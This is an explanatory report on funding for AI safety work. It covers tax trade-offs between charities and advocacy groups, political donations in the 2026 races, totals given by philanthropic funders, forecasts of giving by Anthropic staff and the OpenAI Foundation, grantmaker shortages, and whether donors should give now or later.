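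Giving to a 501(c)(4) group costs a donor more than giving to a charity because gifts to these groups are generally not deductible, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the difference for someone who earns $5 million and gives $1 million in cash to a charity. Since 2026, donors cannot deduct the first 0.5% of income they give away, which is $25,000 in this case. Deducting the other $975,000 saves the donor 35% of that amount in tax, so the gift costs $658,750. The donor could instead give $658,750 to an advocacy group, which would need to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to match the charity. A smaller donor may lose nothing by choosing the advocacy group, since someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way.

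The gap is wider for shares. The Anthropic employee with $1 million of shares that cost her $100,000 gives up about $436,000 by donating them to a charity. If she gives them to an advocacy group instead, she also avoids capital gains tax but gets no deduction, so she gives up $785,800. If she were willing to give up only $436,000, she could give the advocacy group about $555,000 in shares.

The post adds that company matching programmes mostly can't support 501(c)(4) groups. If Anthropic's 3-to-1 match excludes them, an early employee is choosing between $4 million for charities and $555,000 for advocacy. Each advocacy dollar would then have to do more than seven times as much good as a dollar to charity for the two options to be equally good.

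The advocacy group may itself owe tax. As a commenter on *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* pointed out, the group takes over the donor's original purchase price, so selling the shares produces a taxable gain. The tax applies to that gain or to the group's spending on elections and appointments, whichever is smaller, so a group that only lobbies for bills would owe nothing. The commenter thought the rate was usually 35%, but Chung gives 21%.

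### The Bores and Wiener campaigns

Two of the candidates who received the most from AI safety donors had written state AI laws. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, was the main author of the RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator, led the work on SB 53. Both ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Transformer's tracker of federal filings lists $263,000 from Anthropic employees to Bores's campaign and $202,199 to Wiener's. OpenAI employees had given $86,000 to Bores and $93,000 to Wiener by June, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

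These sums are large because many people gave the legal maximum of $7,000 per candidate across a primary and a general election. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that the median Anthropic donor had given $6,500 to campaigns by the end of March. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that candidates prefer direct donations because they control how to spend them. A super PAC may buy an advertisement that embarrasses the candidate it supports.

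Anthropic staff gave far more to super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and five employees gave it another $2.2 million. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at the company, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, which supported Bores. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a network that campaigned against Bores.

Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June, 35% to 39% with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Pro-safety super PACs had spent $19 million supporting him, and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

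The result doesn't show that such gifts are useless, because Lasher was the favourite and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. But replaceability applies to politicians too. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, so a Bores victory would have given safety donors a more committed and expert ally, but not an extra vote. Donors who had given Bores the full $7,000 also had half of it set aside for a general election he never reached, and FEC rules require a losing campaign to refund that money or get it reassigned within 60 days.

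In November, Wiener defeated Connie Chan to win Nancy Pelosi's old seat (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Nobody knows whether the donations affected the outcome.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending partly signals to other politicians who will help or punish them. He also said AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, estimates that gifts to politicians and PACs do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. *Stop donating to AI safety research* repeats this figure but does not verify it, and two elections are far too few to test it.

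#### Anthropic's own gifts

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with linked super PACs, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that the group can use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because if the group would otherwise have paid for that work from unrestricted donations, it can now spend those donations on elections.

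Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic's second gift took the total past $100 million. Another $5,000 from an employee would make little difference there but might do more at a smaller group.

### Whether to fund advocacy instead of research

*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that individuals should move their gifts from research charities to 501(c)(4) advocacy. In 2025 MATS, a training programme for researchers, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. The largest 501(c)(4) group in AI safety spent $310,000 on lobbying that year, while the AI industry spent over $100 million. The post cites a bill that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain other countries. The Senate passed it as part of a defence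 bill, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

The post also argues that companies can ignore safety research that slows them down unless the law requires them to use it. Most foundations can't pay for much lobbying, and funders that can, such as Coefficient Giving, worry about their reputations. Individual donors are therefore best able to fund it.

Some donors had already reached a similar conclusion. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens wrote that policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research. He wanted his donations to increase the chance of a global ban on superintelligent AI that would last until someone proves such AI is safe. Transformer noted that another donor, an AI safety researcher, reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than he earned that year, to Bores, Wiener and other political work on AI safety. The contribution limits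 allowed at most $14,000 of this to go directly to the two campaigns. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who gave to Wiener, raised a narrower concern, telling Mission Local that no law requires AI companies to tell the federal government when their systems cause a cybersecurity incident.

Commenters on the post accepted much of its argument but questioned its use of legal categories. One noted that several 501(c)(3) charities also do advocacy, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop companies from developing more powerful AI. Most of these charities are short of money too, because large funders dislike their message. The post's author agreed that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than the tax category. Another commenter listed several large policy grants from Coefficient Giving that the author had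 missed by searching its database for the word "policy".

The post's spending comparison also went out of date quickly. According to figures Rogelberg took from Transformer, super PACs that favour AI safety had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections by late June, compared with $22 million by their opponents. Industry still spends far more on lobbying, but advocacy as a whole is no longer severely underfunded.

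Quality is harder to judge in advocacy than in research, partly because lobbyists do much of their work in private. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, a donor reports finding it hard to tell which groups were effective or needed money. Advocacy can also do harm beyond wasting the funder's money, which is the main risk with a bad research paper. A clumsy campaign can turn a legislator against the whole subject. One commenter on Dickens's 2024 post, who was raising money for a different organisation, thought PauseAI was probably making things worse.

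Lawmakers also need research to write useful rules, since they can't require a safety test that doesn't exist yet. Coefficient Giving funded Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that AI developers and government institutes now use to assess models before release. The case for moving money to advocacy is therefore strongest where the research exists but companies aren't required to apply it.

A donor who finds the argument convincing can often act on it without losing the tax relief. Advocacy charities can take tax-deductible gifts and may qualify for an employer's match. An Anthropic employee could therefore give them her matched shares and use cash for the 501(c)(4) groups and candidates that aren't eligible for the match.

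## How much AI safety funding there is and how much new donors could add

The value of a gift to research or lobbying depends partly on how much money the field already has. Philanthropists will probably commit about $1.7 billion to AI safety and governance in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Governments and AI companies also spend a lot, but there is no reliable total for either.

### What philanthropists give

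The most complete recent count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November.

| Funder (millions of dollars) | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
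| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes, which include animal welfare. The OpenAI figure is Manifund's own estimate. Counting these three at half their value lowers the total to about $1.6 billion. A LessWrong contributor who used a slightly stricter definition of AI safety also arrived at $1.6 billion. Some money appears in the table twice because funders sometimes give through each other.

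Groups won't spend all this money in 2026. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

Totals for the same funder can differ because they cover different work. Coefficient Giving increased its grants for technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its larger figure for 2025, $351 million, also includes grants for security and training new people. Manifund's $409 million is the sum of public grants from two of its funds, one of which also supports work on other catastrophic risks.

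Older totals are useful only for showing the trend. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an analysis that put the funder's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, about 12% of its total giving. That analysis must have used a narrow definition, since Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 alone. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, more than twice its 2024 total.

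Manifund also runs Trace, a database of AI safety grants. When Trace launched in August 2026, *Announcing Trace* put the total at $2.8 billion, including some rough estimates. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion. If the database is close to complete, this year's philanthropy equals about half of all the AI safety funding it lists.

### What governments and companies spend

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project has £27 million and chose its first 60 grants from more than 800 applications. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and two of the philanthropic funders in Manifund's count, so adding the project to the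 table would count some gifts twice.

According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, thanks to half a dozen public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. Government may no longer be the larger source, because Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024. Government money also comes with conditions that exclude many charities. For example, AI Forge, a programme of the American research agencies DARPA and NSF, offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, but only to projects led by US universities.

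Frontier AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their own safety research, which would be hard to separate from their commercial work because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. They probably spend a lot on it. Coefficient Giving says people doing safety work at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. At $2 million each, 300 of them would cost $600 million, more than all the philanthropy in Manifund's table for 2025.

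Companies also support outside research, though not always with cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Investors have put about $268 million into safety startups, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, and they expect a return. Coefficient Giving also invests in such companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. It does this to avoid having a financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

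### How concentrated the funding is

In early 2025 Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Moskovitz and Tuna, supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Manifund expects that share to fall to 54% in 2026, even though it expects Coefficient Giving to more than double its giving. This is because it also expects large sums from funders that gave little or nothing in 2025, especially the OpenAI Foundation.

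The couple's influence extends beyond Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn used to be the only funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, but Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million recommended. Moskovitz is also one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons. A research group with grants from all three sources could still depend heavily on the couple's money.

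A long list of supporters can hide this kind of dependence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for 2025, including Coefficient Giving, but doesn't give the amount each promised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the five, recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI that year, about 3% of the total.

### How much comes from ordinary earners

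There is little data on smaller donors, but three funds that accept small gifts provide a rough guide for 2025. Donors gave $5.9 million through Manifund and $1.5 million to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $1.2 million. These amounts add up to $8.6 million, or 1.5% of the year's philanthropic total.

This figure includes some money it shouldn't, because wealthy people supply part of Manifund's budget and the Emerging Challenges Fund also paid for work on nuclear weapons and pathogens. But it leaves out what individuals gave directly to research and advocacy groups. Members of Giving What We Can donated more than $50 million to all causes in 2024. If 10–20% of that went to AI safety, it would add up to $5–10 million, some of it given through the same three funds.

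People who give from ordinary salaries probably provided 1% to 3% of philanthropic AI safety funding in 2025. Their share has almost certainly fallen since, because the large funders have tripled their giving. An engineer who donates $90,000 a year can matter a great deal to one small group, but earning to give from a salary now has very little effect on the field's size.

### Which causes AI staff prefer

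Donors who hold shares in AI companies could have a much larger effect if they choose to fund AI safety. Nobody has published a survey of where Anthropic's staff want to give, so the only evidence of their plans is their connections, a few public statements and some early gifts.

Anthropic employees have ties to effective altruism, but the extent of those ties is hard to measure. Transformer reported that Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, had all signed the 10% Pledge. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, a tiny fraction of its staff, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

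People sympathetic to effective altruism don't necessarily give to AI safety. Many effective altruists give to global health, often through GiveWell. Amodei wrote about his donations on GiveWell's blog in 2010. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) quotes a passage in which he judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death", a comparison that matters when choosing between health charities.

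Charities outside AI are preparing for the money. Pollard reported that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been stockpiling cheap mobile phones so it can pay many more people. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. The Information also described charities for neglected causes, including wild animals, preparing for donations from AI staff. These reports are mostly evidence of what the charities hope to receive.

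The donors appear to favour different causes. Some Anthropic employees have given to Bores, Wiener and other candidates who support AI regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded GiveWell, wrote that his colleagues "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review AI companies' safety claims. In November the US Treasury secretary said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

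On this evidence, AI safety might receive between a tenth and two-fifths of the pledged money. One LessWrong contributor guessed that staff had pledged 65% of their equity and would donate 14% of their equity well, meaning mostly to good AI safety work. That 14% is a little over a fifth of what they pledged.

### From pledged shares to yearly funding

Headlines about pledged billions describe a stock of wealth, whereas charities need a yearly income. A simple formula converts one into the other:

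*Yearly funding = V × s ÷ T*

- V is the value that survives, after any fall in the share price and any pledges that donors don't keep.
- s is the share that goes to AI safety.
- T is the number of years over which donors spend it.

Anthropic's employees had pledged shares that, together with the company's match, were worth about $70 billion at the closing price on 23 November 2026. The three cases below start from that figure and compare the result with the $1.7 billion that philanthropists will probably commit this year.

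| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | Halves | Falls by a fifth | Holds |
| Part of the pledges and match that arrives | Half | Three-quarters | All |
| V | $17.5 billion | $42 billion | $70 billion |
| s | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| T | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| **Yearly funding** | **$88 million** | **$840 million** | **$5.6 billion** |
| Compared with 2026 | 5% | 49% | 3.3 times |

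The 20-year period matches the minimum of 5% of assets that private foundations must pay out each year, if the assets don't grow, and the five-year period matches the average payout from donor-advised funds, about 20% a year.

The middle case would increase philanthropic funding by half, the same amount that 9,300 engineers could add by giving $90,000 each. It also depends heavily on what share of their giving the donors direct to AI safety. If they gave 30% instead of 20%, the field would gain another $420 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 in Manifund's table.

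The founders' pledge was worth about $118 billion at the same price and would add another $1.4 billion a year under the middle assumptions. But seven people control that money, so an average rate of follow-through is a poor guide to what they will do. The calculation leaves out Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which may give little to outside safety groups.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already owns its shares, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The March 2026 funding round implied a value of about $220 billion for the stake. Olson's lower figure of $130 billion is 26% of $500 billion,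 so it probably uses an older valuation of the company.

The OpenAI Foundation is now the richest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times story cited in IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars. At that pace it would approve $1.5 billion a year, less than 1% of its assets.

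Only part of this will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and its first programmes include curing diseases and "AI resilience". The resilience programme covers the safety of AI models as well as biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants. As of 1 November, it had not published a list of these grants, offered safety groups no way to apply, and had publicly named only three members of the resilience team.

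Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, suspects that the Foundation will eventually become a private foundation and have to distribute about 5% of its assets a year. Five percent of its year-end assets would be more than $8 billion. If resilience kept its present share, about 13% of the $1 billion, it would receive roughly $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving will commit to AI safety in 2026.

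### Testing the published forecasts

The best-known forecast is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money in May 2026: $220 billion at the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. If the owners of this $370 billion spent 10% of it a year, they would give $37 billion a year to all causes. If both companies doubled in value and the rate rose to 15%, they would give about $100 billion a year.

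Her estimate of the assets has held up well. She assumed the founders owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion. They own about 10%, but the company listed at about $1.5 trillion, so their pledge is worth more than she expected. At November's Anthropic prices, the three pools come to about $408 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger gave a rough figure of $400 billion in July.

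The payout rate is much more doubtful. Ransohoff considered 10% conservative because foundations pay out 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger called 10% "not a crazy assumption" but stressed that it was highly uncertain. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that even the wealthy have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year. He added that the forecast might still be too low, because donors who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years have good reason to spend before then.

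In *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, Vota (2026) applied the 5% rule for private foundations to the new money and got about $17 billion a year. Applying a different rate to each of Ransohoff's pools gives a similar total of roughly $15 billion a year: $1.5 billion from the OpenAI Foundation at its present pace, $12 billion from employees' accounts at the usual 20%, and about $1.4 billion from the founders at the top of Reich's range. That total is well under half of Ransohoff's lower figure and even further below the $50–100 billion a year in CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026). It would still exceed the Gates Foundation's yearly spending, which Ransohoff puts at about $9 billion.

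These forecasts all cover giving to every cause. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) covers only AI safety, using a scenario model in which yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. The model starts from $0.22 billion in 2025, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year, and philanthropic funding is already about four times the model's figure for 2027.

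The later figures in Chuzeville's model look too high. They require $3.17 billion a year from the OpenAI Foundation, about 13 times what Manifund expects for 2026. The founders would have to supply another $3.68 billion a year from a pool of $78 billion. If they paid out 10% of that pool each year, almost half of their giving would need to go to AI safety. The main result leaves out the employees, who can give sooner than the founders. Chuzeville describes the model as a set of scenarios to criticise, not a prediction.

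More optimistic estimates come from LessWrong. In March 2026, a contributor guessed that around $100 billion of Anthropic's equity, a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, might eventually fund work on the long-term future. A later post on the forum estimated that 7% of the company, counting the stakes of founders, staff and investors, would fund good AI safety work. At the listing price, that is about $105 billion, or more than $10 billion a year over a decade.

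This differs from the middle case mostly because the two assume different amounts of staff pledges. The later post assumed that employees had pledged about 16% of the company, while TechCrunch estimated the pledges and the match together at under 5%. The post's writer called its numbers quick guesses and told readers not to defer to them, and TechCrunch's figures at least fit the terms in Anthropic's filing. Because of the lockups, 2028 will be the first full year in which anyone can check the forecasts against actual grants.

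## How fast the money can be spent, and whether to give now or later

Under the middle forecast, Anthropic's employees would add $840 million a year to AI safety funding, but the money has no effect until someone finds a use for it. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

### From a budget to a working project

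Grantmakers first have to find projects to fund. A single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, but some of the best ideas are never submitted. So grantmakers also go to conferences, read new research, and ask the researchers what they would do with a million dollars.

Grantmakers then judge the plan and the people. In AI safety, they mostly rely on experience, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants, and only occasionally do calculations. Because applicants may exaggerate, they also talk to former co-workers and independent experts. Speed matters too. Coefficient Giving gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. One of its grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that a slower decision would probably have lost them.

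Sometimes a funder wants to support a project that nobody is running, so it has to find a founder. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is a call for founders. Manifund lists grants from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand.

After a grant arrives, an organisation still has to hire and manage people. Kairos, which runs programmes that bring people into AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. If it does, at least three-quarters of its staff will have been there for less than a year. Even an organisation that doubles every year, which is very fast, takes more than three years to grow tenfold.

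Managers are harder to find than junior staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of three years of posts about hiring, describes a good supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* describes shortages of programme managers, operations staff, founders and leaders as well. A grant to hire ten junior researchers may achieve little if the organisation can't find anyone to supervise them.

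### How many grantmakers the field needs

In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If the estimate is right, they each directed an average of roughly $9–19 million of the $566 million that philanthropists gave in 2025.

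Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had far fewer staff relative to the amount it granted. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, reported that it had three grant investigators for more than $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million each. At that rate, about 21 people could handle $1 billion a year.

Other figures from Coefficient Giving differ widely. A spring 2026 hiring notice for its catastrophic-risk teams put the average at more than $10 million a year per grantmaker. Muehlhauser (2026) told applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new AI grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. According to Manifund, by November 2026 Coefficient Giving had 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams, which were on track to commit about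 $1 billion.

| Basis for the estimate | Grants per person per year | People needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Technical team, 2025 | $47 million | 21 |
| Average for catastrophic-risk teams, spring 2026 | Over $10 million | Up to 100 |
| Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new hire | Over $30 million | Up to 33 |
| AI teams, November 2026 | $23 million | 43 |

The figure of 21 is probably too low. The technical team tripled during the year, and colleagues from other teams helped with large grants by checking non-technical matters such as the quality of an organisation's board.

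The rate also depends on the kind of grant. Renewing a large grant to a familiar organisation can be quick, but finding a founder for a new one takes far more staff time per dollar. Coefficient Giving has been shifting towards the slower kind, and Muehlhauser says it had to close a call for proposals to do so. Spending on computing power could raise the rate again. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes paying for AI systems to do much of the research, which would let one grantmaker spend a great deal without waiting for anyone to hire staff.

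The number of grantmakers has grown since these warnings. Coefficient Giving's technical team has added at least three people, Matt MacDermott and Aidan Ewart in January 2026 and Erin Robertson in May. Mendel had hoped to hire three or four. Manifund counts about 140 people working on AI safety across all the funders in its table, including about 75 at Coefficient Giving, 18 at Longview, 12 at Astralis and 11 at Macroscopic. These figures include a share of support staff, whom Hazell left out, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

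#### Whether there is really a shortage

Most of the evidence for a shortage comes from Coefficient Giving's own staff, often in job advertisements, or from 80,000 Hours, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Some readers doubt there is one. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

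Muehlhauser replied that some organisations were deliberately looking for other funders, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. A third group was waiting for its staff to find time for them, and only that group was affected by a shortage of grantmakers.

Another commenter divided a rough estimate of 1,400 people working in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, which seemed manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number who could work in the field with funding mattered more. Rejected applicants were blunter, and one accused organisations of begging for applications and then turning qualified people away.

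The shortage seems real, but it partly reflects the funders' own standards. Mendel was told he was the only candidate left when he got his offer, so the job might have stayed empty if he had refused. He conceded that Coefficient Giving perhaps should lower its hiring standard much further. It could also investigate each grant less thoroughly, as it has begun to do, and accept more mistakes.

### Whether the grants stayed as good

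Mendel wrote that the technical team's grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million a year as it tripled its staff, and that the team thought the grants' impact per dollar had "stayed about the same". If so, the team had lacked people to find good projects rather than the projects themselves.

He gives the example of Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something ambitious in software verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They founded Theorem, a company that later raised money from investors at a high valuation. Both founders said they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

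This is good evidence that a grantmaker can create an opportunity as well as choose one, but weak evidence about the average grant, because Mendel picked the example and a high valuation doesn't show that the company has made AI safer. The team also judged its own work, in a post meant to attract applicants, before most of the year's grants could have produced results. The team published no scores or method that an outsider could check.

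One critic in the comments thought most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to recognise work on the hardest parts of AI alignment. If so, the team could see all its grants as equally good and still miss some of the most valuable research.

The claim also covers a much smaller expansion than the one in 2026. Coefficient Giving now encourages groups to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. This may attract better people and allow better experiments, but each dollar will pay for less of a researcher's time.

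### Training grantmakers and starting new funds

There are still few ways to learn grantmaking. MATS, the training programme for researchers, offers places on Coefficient Giving's technical team, where fellows help investigate grants and plan new organisations. 80,000 Hours also lists some projects in the Astra Fellowship and a philanthropy course run by the charity Ambitious Impact. A contributor to *What's wrong with grantmaking* was preparing a course on the fundamentals of AI safety grantmaking.

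Funders are also giving more people authority to spend. Manifund reports that about 40 people can now approve the Survival and Flourishing Fund's early Speculation Grants, from a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. Lightcone Commons expected its first round to be about twice the planned size, but had published no results by 1 November. It now hopes to run rounds monthly instead of quarterly.

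In October, Coefficient Giving appointed someone to lead its work advising donors. A smaller new group, Counterfactual Capital, plans to advise people who want to fund neglected parts of AI safety.

There may still be too few organisations to fund. EA Funds gave this as a reason for starting the Transformative AI Fund. It argued that the field has many courses and fellowships for individuals but little help for founders, and that whether a pilot project happens can depend on a first $25,000. Large funders rarely make grants that small, so funding pilots is one of the few ways an ordinary salaried donor can help the field prepare for billionaires' money.

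### Kaufman's case for giving early

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who normally gives away half his income, was considering giving some of his savings too. He expected Anthropic's staff to bring billions of dollars to the causes he cared about, so he used the example of a charity that receives $1 million in gifts one year and $10 million the next. He knew from running his own project that expansion takes time, and he wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before its largest funder began supporting it.

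How much an early donor gains depends on how quickly the value of the marginal dollar falls. If it halves whenever the budget doubles, as Anschell thought plausible, then:

*Advantage of giving now = later budget ÷ present budget*

For Kaufman's charity, a dollar now does ten times as much good as a dollar next year. If the value falls by only 30% with each doubling, a dollar now does 3.3 times as much.

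The whole field will grow more slowly than that charity. The table applies both assumptions to the three forecasts for Anthropic's employees and assumes that other philanthropic funding stays at its 2026 level of $1.7 billion.

| Forecast | Later budget compared with 2026 | Advantage of giving now if value halves per doubling | Advantage if value falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 1.03 times |
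| Middle | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| High | 4.3 times | 4.3 times | 2.1 times |

Kaufman correctly predicted that money would become less scarce, but it happened sooner than he expected and for a different reason. The field's philanthropic funding roughly tripled in 2026, mostly because existing funders gave more. But the value of a donated dollar may fall very slowly if Mendel is right that Coefficient Giving's grants stayed equally good as they tripled in 2025. Kaufman told a commenter that his argument was more about steady growth than falling value. A charity can do more with $1.2 million followed by $10 million than with $1.1 million followed by $10.1 million, because it can use the early money to prepare for the rest.

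#### Objections to Kaufman's argument

One commenter gave Anthropic a 50% chance of never listing its shares, but it listed them in November 2026. Another expected most newly rich employees to become more selfish and find reasons to keep the money, since few people under 40 have ever given away millions soon after a windfall. That remains possible. A third pointed out that recent cuts in American and European aid might affect global health more than anything Anthropic's staff do.

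The most interesting objection was that large funders can move money between years. If Coefficient Giving expected a large increase in donations in 2027, it would already be spending more in 2025 and 2026, until a dollar did about as much good in each year. A small donor would then gain little by giving sooner. This is sound in theory, but it assumes that the large funder can predict the increase.

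### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell

Events soon tested that assumption. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for the programmes that GiveWell, the charity evaluator, would recommend in 2026. Seven months later it raised the amount to $1 billion, as it announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The increase nearly doubled the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade.

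Coefficient Giving described this as a one-off surge, mainly because it expected more money later from Good Ventures and other donors. Its reasons were much the same as Kaufman's. It wanted to save lives while that was still cheap, and to give charities time to hire and expand before the larger sums arrived. It also said that poor countries may need less aid if advanced AI makes the world much richer. It warned that the expected money depended on "extremely volatile assets" and might never appear.

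Spending faster meant accepting less effective grants. Coefficient Giving had been willing to pay about $50 for each extra year of healthy life, and it raised this limit to $100. A donor whose next dollar went to a project right at the limit would do half as much good after the change. Waiting does more good when money is about to become scarcer. The limit had also been about $100 in 2022 and 2023, and someone who held money back then and gave it when the limit was $50 would have done twice as much good per dollar, before counting investment returns.

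GiveWell also has to find enough programmes to fund. GiveWell (2026) reported granting $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million by the middle of 2026, and expected the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's allocation alone could cover nearly all of that total. One contributor to *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that money already received or expected might use up GiveWell's capacity, so other donors' gifts would add little.

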